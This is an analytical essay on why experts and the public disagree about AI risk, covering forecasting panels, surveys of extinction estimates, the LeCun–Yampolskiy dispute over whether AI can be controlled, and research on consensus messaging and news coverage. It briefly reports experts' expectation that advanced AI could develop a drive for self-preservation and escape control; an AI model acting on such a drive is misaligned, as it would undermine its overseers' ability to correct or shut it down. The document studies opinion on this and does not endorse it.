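The experts Grace and colleagues surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. They gave the same chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

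The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The corresponding median date for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

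These dates may be too late, because the panel has underestimated progress before. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI's score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasters in a similar exercise for 2025 did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

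### Whether people can control it

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and disagree mainly about whether AI can be kept under control. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct the two men's arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, with each person's own AI assistant blocking hostile systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance.

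Koçak and colleagues used language models to break guests' statements into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises. They found 209 conclusions about extinction risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared each optimistic chain with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, looking for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The table compares these with what we would expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

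| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the rest concerned definitions. So these experts mostly accept the same current facts and want the same outcome, but differ over how AI will develop and whether its failures will be recoverable. The result for values is less certain than the others because speakers left over 40% of their value judgments unstated, and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found nothing invented, but they didn't check how the models classified disagreements. The sample is also limited to guests whom one host, Fridman, chose to interview.

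The optimists have different reasons for their optimism. Ten speakers argued, as in the overhyped narrative, that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. Others expected powerful machines but thought designed systems would lack the drives that make evolved creatures dangerous.

To find the beliefs behind such differences, Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. He found two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that developers could simply turn off a misbehaving system and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. This is some evidence that people's answers can follow a story, although the clusters overlap. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic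 risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field suggests that many skeptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of participants knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come first. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed participants' views. One short reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism, but the result doesn't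 support that idea.

His comparison between professions is even weaker. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

### How quickly society will absorb it

Even experts who expect very capable AI disagree about what it would do to the economy. The research group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on this question. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) explains that some people expect AI that automates its own research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so large. Grace and colleagues' respondents were also unsure, giving a median 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would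 within thirty years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040. Experts gave an average 35% chance that it will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will rival the rise of humans. Experts thought the comparison with electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, was the most likely, but they gave the two larger ones the same chance combined.

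The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so its answers are rare evidence of how well forecasts persist. About 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast on the ten-point scale. But one point on that scale separates credit cards from electricity, so a person in this group could still have changed their view a lot.

In Koçak and colleagues' study, optimists' and pessimists' conclusions about jobs were incompatible in only 37% of pairs, compared with 82% for extinction. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether governments must act.

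### Which harms come first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk, and they point out that an organization focused on existential risk ran the survey. In June and July 2024 they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

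The 3.4% depends partly on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment separately. Together these categories account for at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several of them. More importantly, they asked for only one worry, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but considers a flood of misinformation certain could reasonably name misinformation.

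The two surveys conflict less than the criticism suggests. Grace and colleagues also had researchers rate 11 dangers separately, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share of researchers who thought it deserved extreme concern. Researchers in both surveys ranked extinction below more familiar harms, but many in the 2023 survey still thought it had a real chance of happening.

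These priorities vary with beliefs about capabilities. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype as their main worry (10% against 2%). Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in powerful AI goes with both fear and enthusiasm, as it does in Morris's Doom and Hype narratives.

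Experts from other fields have different priorities. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026, their top concerns included labor market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. Some of these differences may reflect different values. In Koçak and colleagues' study, Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, offered evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her evidence, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that people should want.

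### When the two sides compared notes

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagreed about AI risk because they had heard different arguments, in which case sharing the arguments should bring their views closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

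Neither group changed its position much after studying the other's case. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the remaining disagreement mainly to different expectations about AI's long-term future and about who bears the burden of proof.

The size of the gap helps explain why. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means about 1 to 832. To move from the lower figure to the higher one, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. In the earlier example of an information cascade, each private signal doubled or halved the odds, so a skeptic would need nearly eight independent signals, all pointing to danger. Arguments about events decades away rarely provide evidence that strong.

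Superforecasters and experts agree on more now than they did in the 2023 collaboration. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, so the speed of progress is no longer a main point of disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, though a person can believe that and still consider extinction very unlikely.

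### How experts differ from the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public.

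Experts and the public had similar levels of concern about other dangers. About 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both feared that regulation would be too weak. But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%).

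The size of the gap between experts and the public in overall outlook depends mostly on how pollsters measure the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But 42% of the institute's public participants also expected a positive effect, so the gap was about 16 points, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. People who agree to make detailed forecasts may be unusually interested in technology, and the surveys' different answer options may also have contributed to the smaller gap.

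In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the difference in Germany. They surveyed 119 academic experts and about 1,100 members of the public (1,110 in their summary, 1,100 in their analysis). Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

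| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues emphasize that the groups weigh risk differently. Perceived benefit affected experts' overall rating about three times as strongly as perceived risk, but only about twice as strongly for the public. Yet this doesn't explain why the public is more negative. With all ratings on the −100 to 100 scale, the equation for experts is:

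overall rating = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Putting the public's average risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) into this equation gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual −19.7. If the public weighed risks and benefits as experts do, it would be about as negative as it is now. The groups differ because the public sees more risk and much less benefit than experts do.

Experts expected some events in the extinction narrative much less than the public did, including AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of AI. But in a survey by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. This suggests that people who know the technology well are more likely to combine a hopeful story with a frightening one.

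Experts can also misjudge the public. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast host Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults reported doing so. Yam acknowledges that some adults were probably using AI without realizing it.

### Who counts as an expert

Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on Pew's study, says in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that there is "no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew drew its experts from speakers and authors at 21 conferences, ranging from technical meetings to business events such as the AI in Finance Summit. Brauner and colleagues found experts partly through their own contacts, and 62 of their 119 experts described themselves only as well-informed or as having basic knowledge.

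The choice of people matters even more for estimates of extinction risk.

| Who answered | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
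| Audience at the Harvard book talk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on unhindered | 50% |

Kestin and Soares adapted their question for the Harvard audience from the 2023 survey, and partly attribute the tenfold difference to who chose to come. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* similarly said that people who work on AI ethics are unlikely to attend the summit. Estimates that individuals volunteer to journalists are even less representative. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists an estimate of 50%, with no date, from the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, and one of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

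Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 experts, and about 13% responded. Of those, 56% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public. For the share among everyone emailed to be as low as the public's, only about 11% of the experts who didn't respond could expect a positive effect, so non-response could change the size of the gap but almost certainly didn't create it. The gender mix also affects the result. Among the experts who responded, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, and the overall figure implies that about three quarters of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the 56% would fall to about 50%.

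Non-response is a bigger problem for a figure as small as O'Donovan and colleagues' 3.4%. They invited 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. The 4,260 people analysed were 4.3% of those invited. If researchers who fear extinction were half as likely as others to answer a survey about responsible innovation, the true figure would be nearly 7%. If they were twice as likely, it would be under 2%. Either way, few researchers would name extinction as their main worry.

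The four parts of the disagreement also call for different kinds of knowledge. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting. Machine learning researchers know most about what current systems can do, and safety researchers have thought hardest about how to control them. Economists can better judge how quickly firms will change, which is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) recruited 69 of them for a study of AI's economic effects. None of these groups has special authority on which harms matter most.

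## How the public hears expert disagreement

Most people see headlines about surveys of AI experts rather than the surveys themselves. A headline has room for a single number, and the choice of number can change the story. For example, headlines about the 2023 survey of AI researchers could give different numbers for "catastrophe" and all be true, even if they all used the word to mean the worst outcome the survey offered, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

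| Headline | Figure behind it | Story it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher puts risk of catastrophe at 5% | The median | Depends on what the reader expected |
| Nearly four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe | 38% of respondents | Extinction |
| Most AI researchers put risk of catastrophe below 10% | The other 62% | AI as normal technology |
| Two in three AI researchers think AI likelier to end well than badly | 68% of respondents | Abundance |
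| Experts are split over risk of catastrophe | The wide range of answers | Perhaps whichever one the reader already believes |
| Scientist sees 99% chance of AI catastrophe | One person's estimate | Extinction |

The last headline uses the highest estimate Field mentions, Roman Yampolskiy's, which comes from outside the survey. The second and third describe the same survey answers, split at 10%. The first could alarm someone who thought experts had ruled out extinction and reassure someone who had heard only from Yampolskiy.

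At most about one in eight of the survey's respondents can have thought catastrophe at least as likely as not, so they didn't form the two camps of similar size that "split" suggests, one expecting catastrophe and the other not. The average answer was 9%. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, including the 38% who gave 10% or more, so their answers contributed at least 4.4 points to that average (0.38 × 10 + 0.12 × 5). That leaves at most 4.6 points. Raising 1% of respondents from 10% to 50% adds 0.4 points to the average, so 4.6 points is enough to raise 11.5% of them, or about one in eight allowing for rounding.

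These headlines mix two kinds of percentage. In the second, 38% is a share of people and 10% is a probability, so a hurried reader could think that experts see a 38% chance of catastrophe. Similar numbers can also refer to different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. These estimates differ from the 5% from 2023 because they concern 24 separate dangers, and because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

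### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

Most research on how people react to uncertain experts concerns subjects other than AI, such as vaccines, climate change and chemical hazards. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) grouped 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in total, by four kinds of uncertainty. They counted an effect as positive if people believed a message more, trusted its source more or became more willing to follow its advice.

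| Kind of uncertainty | How it might sound in a report on AI | Effects in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: a probability or a range | "The typical researcher says 5%" | Positive or none |
| Consensus: experts or findings conflict | "Experts are split" | Negative or none |
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | "Much about these systems remains unknown" | Mixed |
| Scientific: any finding may change | "Future research may revise this estimate" | Mixed, from few studies |

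A reporter can therefore present the same survey in a way that usually leaves credibility intact or in one that often damages it. Gustafson and Rice say they found no positive effects of disagreement, but their own table lists one, from a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields. Many of the experiments were small and used students. Results are also hard to compare because researchers measure uncertainty in so many ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counts 68 measures in 58 studies. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) reports a larger experiment, with 2,247 Americans, in which three of the four kinds of uncertainty had no significant effect. Disagreement did some damage when the subject was climate change but none when it was food labels or dangerous machinery.

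The probabilities in most of these studies come from measurements, as a chemist's error range does, but the 5% p(doom) summarizes opinions about something that has never happened. Readers who realize this may take the number as another sign that experts are guessing.

In this research, a negative effect means that people believed the message less, whatever it said. So hearing that experts disagree should weaken both warnings and reassurances about AI. But in one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading that scientists disagreed about a vaccine's safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive. If people react the same way to AI, a report that experts are split could reinforce whatever story they already believe.

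### Two experts side by side

Journalists often cover a dispute by quoting one expert from each side. This becomes *false balance* when the two sides get equal space even though expert opinion is not evenly divided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that adding how many experts are on each side doesn't fully correct the problem.

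Koehler showed each of 393 Americans one of four economic statements, along with the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was divided on two of the statements and mostly agreed on the other two. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side. Although everyone saw the percentages, people who also read the comments perceived less agreement on the statements with a strong consensus, and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements.

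In related experiments with film reviews, the effect was larger when participants had to rate each comment. Koehler suggests it could also be larger in real news, where a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

Experts agree strongly enough on some questions about AI for false balance to matter. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers were seriously concerned about the spread of false information, and the same share of economists agreed with Koehler's statement about taxi fares. A program on this subject that pairs a worried researcher with an unworried one will probably make experts seem more divided than they are.

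Extinction is more like the statements in Koehler on which experts were divided, so hearing from both sides should do less harm, but the choice of guests can still mislead people. Koehler mentions that two conflicting opinions may pull people's judgments toward the midpoint between them. If a broadcaster invites Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at about zero, the midpoint is around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. This could happen even if nobody believes either guest. A researcher could test for it by showing people such a debate and asking them what a typical expert thinks.

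### Incompetence, bias or a hard question

When experts disagree, people may conclude that the question is hard, that some of the experts are incompetent, or that some have an interest in one answer. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, studied these explanations with 342 Americans and 56 forecasts on subjects such as terrorism, the economy and climate change. Participants rated how much experts disagreed about each forecast, how competent and biased the experts were, and how complex and random the subject was. The researchers then looked at which ratings went with perceived disagreement, rather than asking people directly why experts disagree.

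People who said they knew little about a subject saw more disagreement where experts seemed less competent. Those who said they knew more saw more disagreement where experts seemed biased by private interests or ideology. Only people who did well on tests of reasoning linked disagreement to complexity and randomness, and they also linked it to bias.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that anyone blamed a dispute on bias. Competence ratings explained only 11% of the variation in perceived disagreement among people with lower reasoning scores. People may also accept several explanations at once. In an earlier American survey that Dieckmann and colleagues cite, 55% of respondents chose all three of incompetence, self-interest and lack of knowledge.

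None of the 56 forecasts was about AI. If the pattern holds for AI, people who feel they understand it will be the most likely to suspect experts' motives. Public education about AI could then increase distrust of AI experts, unless it also explained why its future is so hard to predict.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

The most common accusation of bias in the AI debate is that company leaders warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and worth buying, or because they hope to write rules that burden their rivals. If a chief executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

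That reasoning covers only people who gain from the warning. A researcher gets no publicity from one answer among 2,778 in a survey. In Field's survey, participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, so industry staff were, if anything, less alarmed. If the warnings were marketing, they should have been more alarmed. This is weak evidence, because the industry average probably comes from only 14 people. Safety researchers were by far the most worried, at 1.57, and a skeptic could reply that their funding depends on the danger. But a company also has an interest in saying its products are safe, and it can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

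The public's distrust of AI scientists seems to come mainly from a different source, a perceived lack of prudence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study, published in 2025, of a national probability sample of American adults. Researchers asked about the credibility, prudence, and freedom from bias of scientists and their work, their willingness to correct mistakes, and their benefit to people. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly on prudence, because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more familiar, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the negative views.

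If people mainly thought of AI experts as salespeople, perceived bias should have explained the gap. But the respondents were judging scientists, and they may think differently of chief executives. A reputation for carelessness could even make warnings more believable. Someone who thinks AI scientists don't foresee the consequences of their work has reason to doubt their promises to control AI and to take seriously a story in which they lose control of it.

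The study also found that views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of climate scientists or scientists in general. The lead author, Dror Walter, said that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". The two parties have since diverged in their concern about AI, so the finding may already be out of date.

Giving people the same warning from different speakers would test the marketing explanation directly. If that explanation matters, people should find the warning less credible from an AI company than from a scientist. In an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults, Zhang (2026) varied whether information about AI risks came from scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science figures or an AI, and recorded how credible people found it and how much they feared AI. The published data could help test the explanation.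 A similar experiment in the United States should include people who have left AI companies, because their warnings are harder to explain as marketing when they have given up well-paid jobs.

### From perceived consensus to policy

If disagreement makes people discount a claim, agreement ought to make them accept it. Under the *gateway belief model*, this could happen in three steps. First, people hear a *consensus message*, a statement of what share of experts agree on a claim, and revise their own estimate of that share. The new estimate changes what they believe and how much they worry. Those changes increase their support for action.

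In 2015, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues tested the model by telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers reported that beliefs about climate change and support for action increased in turn.

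In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalyzed the original paper's data. That paper had combined the two groups when it reported changes in belief and support, so it didn't show whether the message had caused them. When Kahan compared the groups, those who had read the message scored only 1.3 points higher on belief in climate change and 2.5 points higher on support for action, on scales from 0 to 100. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

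Van der Linden and colleagues replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test. By that test, the message did affect some beliefs. They added that a message can influence support indirectly even when its overall effect is too small to detect. They also cited a replication with 6,301 people, in which the message increased every belief they measured as well as support for action.

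Kahan was right that the first experiment didn't establish the whole chain, but it couldn't rule it out either. Only 115 of its 1,104 participants were in the control group, and Kahan's figures imply that the true effect on support could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. The replication is much stronger evidence that a consensus message can change beliefs, at least briefly.

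These experiments don't settle how the message persuades people. Researchers randomised who saw the message, but not how much each person's estimate of scientific agreement changed, and people whose estimates changed most may have been more open to persuasion in general. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) suggests that the message also works by changing what people think of climate scientists themselves.

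*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study, with 10,527 participants. The table compares those who read the 97% message with a control group. The last column shows where an average reader of the message would rank in the control group if scores followed a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

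| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% of the control group |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect shrinks at every step, and at the last step it is too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also volunteers, and two thirds of them had university degrees. Even the small changes may not last. Kahan cites a study by other researchers in which a consensus message made people think human-caused climate change was more likely, but the difference had faded within six months.

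Većkalov and colleagues found that the message corrected estimates of agreement most among people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists, because these groups had underestimated it most. But in an experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review, reporting a stronger consensus on environmental policy reduced support among people who distrusted scientists, perhaps because unanimity looked like collusion. Both results can be right, because a person can learn what experts think and still reject it. An accusation of marketing makes rejection easier, because more signatures on a warning then look like a bigger campaign.

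### A consensus about what?

Experts agree far less about extinction from AI than climate scientists do about human-caused warming, where the usual figure is 97%. The nearest thing to a consensus message is probably that 77% of respondents in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An opponent could answer that 43% called such risks overstated.

A share of 77% may also be too low to persuade anyone. Većkalov and colleagues gave a third group the 97% figure and also told them that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. Adding the 88% figure had no further effect on belief, worry or support. The researchers suggest 88% may leave too much room for doubt, but participants had also guessed the figure fairly accurately beforehand, so most had little to learn.

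*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that applied the gateway belief model to AI. People who read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI perceived more agreement, and those who perceived more agreement tended to have more favorable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. Hope linked perceived agreement to support more strongly among people who thought scientists work well together, while beliefs did so more strongly among those who didn't. The effect on support was indirect, so Kahan's objection to the climate study may apply here too. The message was also about benefits, and people might respond differently to agreement about a danger, especially one they already doubt.

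*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which some participants were told that 97% of climate scientists agree and others that 63% do. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI using real results from different surveys and questions, which vary about that widely. It would show how much agreement people need to hear about before they change their minds, and whether a modest majority persuades them or makes them think the matter is unsettled.

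### What people think experts believe

Telling people what experts believe moves their estimates toward the true figure, so the effect depends on whether they started too high or too low. Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change raise belief because most people underestimate that consensus. If Americans imagine that most AI researchers expect extinction, telling them about the 5% median estimate should make them less worried. Predicting the effect therefore requires measuring the public's *second-order beliefs*, meaning what people think experts believe.

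These beliefs probably matter more for extinction than for other AI risks. People can see layoffs and fake videos for themselves, but *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) observes that awareness of existential risk may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They also asked each group to predict both groups' answers. Comparing the predictions with the real answers shows how well each group understands the other's views.

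The two groups made similar forecasts. Half of the researchers thought there was at least a 25% chance of a machine that can feel by 2034, and half of the public thought there was at least a 30% chance. In both groups, the median year by which people thought such a machine was as likely as not was 2050. But when guessing what each group had forecast, both tended to give earlier dates than the real forecasts, although they judged their own group accurately when Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached. The public therefore seems to have thought that researchers expected feeling machines sooner than researchers did.

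That may be because people hear mostly from experts who expect dramatic change. A researcher who predicts little change for decades rarely makes the news. If the same bias affects beliefs about danger, the public will overestimate how alarmed experts are, and accurate reporting will reassure more people than it frightens. The public could also underestimate experts' alarm, since someone who has heard that the warnings are marketing may think hardly any independent experts share them.

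Pollsters could ask people for their own estimate of AI risk, and to guess the median estimate in the 2023 survey and the share of researchers who gave at least 10%. They could then show the true figures to a random half and ask everyone for their own estimate again a few weeks later. If people rely on experts, those who guessed too high should lower their own estimates and those who guessed too low should raise them. If they already have a story that doesn't depend on experts, their guesses will improve and their own estimates will stay the same.

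### Three kinds of advice for reporters

One approach is to report the spread of expert opinion. Evidence on technical uncertainty supports this, because stating uncertainty in numbers rarely harms credibility. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which expressing uncertainty in words slightly reduced trust, while expressing it in numbers did not. For AI, though, expert estimates of the risk run from about zero to 99%, which a reader could fairly take to mean that nobody knows. The median and the shares of experts above and below 10% are more informative than the extremes.

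Another option is to report what experts agree on. Consensus messages reliably improve people's knowledge of what experts think, and AI researchers agree strongly enough about misinformation to report it this way, but not about extinction. Reporting only the questions on which experts agree would also hide the dispute that readers most want to understand, and critics would soon point that out. Even where agreement is strong, the 27-country test gives little reason to expect that reporting it would change support for policy much.

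The remaining approach is to explain why experts disagree. People who get no explanation may assume the experts are incompetent or biased, and Dieckmann and colleagues suggest teaching people about complexity and randomness. They didn't test whether this works, but other studies provide some support. In a study of 750 people that Gustafson and Rice cite, people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limits. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares asked how confident people were in their own estimates of extinction risk. The unusually sympathetic audience had just heard counterarguments, yet confidence rose overall, so hearing objections evidently doesn't have to leave people unsure what to think.

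The best way to report expert disagreement about extinction is probably to give both the spread of estimates and the reasons for it. A report could give the median estimate and the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, then add that researchers disagree mainly about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. An experiment could compare this version with "experts are split" by asking readers of each what a typical researcher believes, why researchers disagree, and whether any of them are just trying to sell something.

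## How news, online communities and personal contacts pass stories on

Most people hear stories about AI on the news, in reposts online or from someone they know, and few read a careful account of why experts disagree. Most researchers who study this process observe what people publish and whom they talk to rather than run randomised experiments, so their work shows which stories circulate and where, but rarely who persuaded whom.

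### What the news carries

In the first half of 2026, most news about AI was about business. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reviewed 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 markets. Sanchis works for CARMA, a commercial firm that analyses media coverage for public relations departments, and she doesn't explain how the firm classified the articles. CARMA tracked 16 narratives. The most common presented AI as a productivity miracle, followed by calls for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an arms race between countries. "AI as an existential threat" was one of the 16 but wasn't among the top four. Some of the 16, such as the call for guardrails, are closer to frames than to narratives.

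The coverage became more negative, with positive articles falling from 57% in 2025 to 47% and negative ones rising from 13% to 28%. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries (though its list of national samples adds up to 6,000) and asked which of eight dangers they considered serious.

| Danger | Share of distrust in the news | Share of the public calling it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
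| Misinformation | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias | 5% | 20% |
| Help with making dangerous materials | 1% | 22% |

The two columns rank the dangers in nearly the same order. People may worry about what they see in the news, editors may choose subjects their readers already worry about, or both may respond to the same events. People could choose as many dangers as they liked, and the public column adds up to 303%, so the average person chose about three. This is further evidence that few people have only one worry about AI.

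The share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%, while the signs of trust found in news coverage fell from 35% to 26%. Sanchis suggests that everyday use of AI, as well as headlines, now shapes opinion. These opposite trends are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply absorb the tone of what they read, although a question about people's strongest feeling doesn't measure how much fear they also had.

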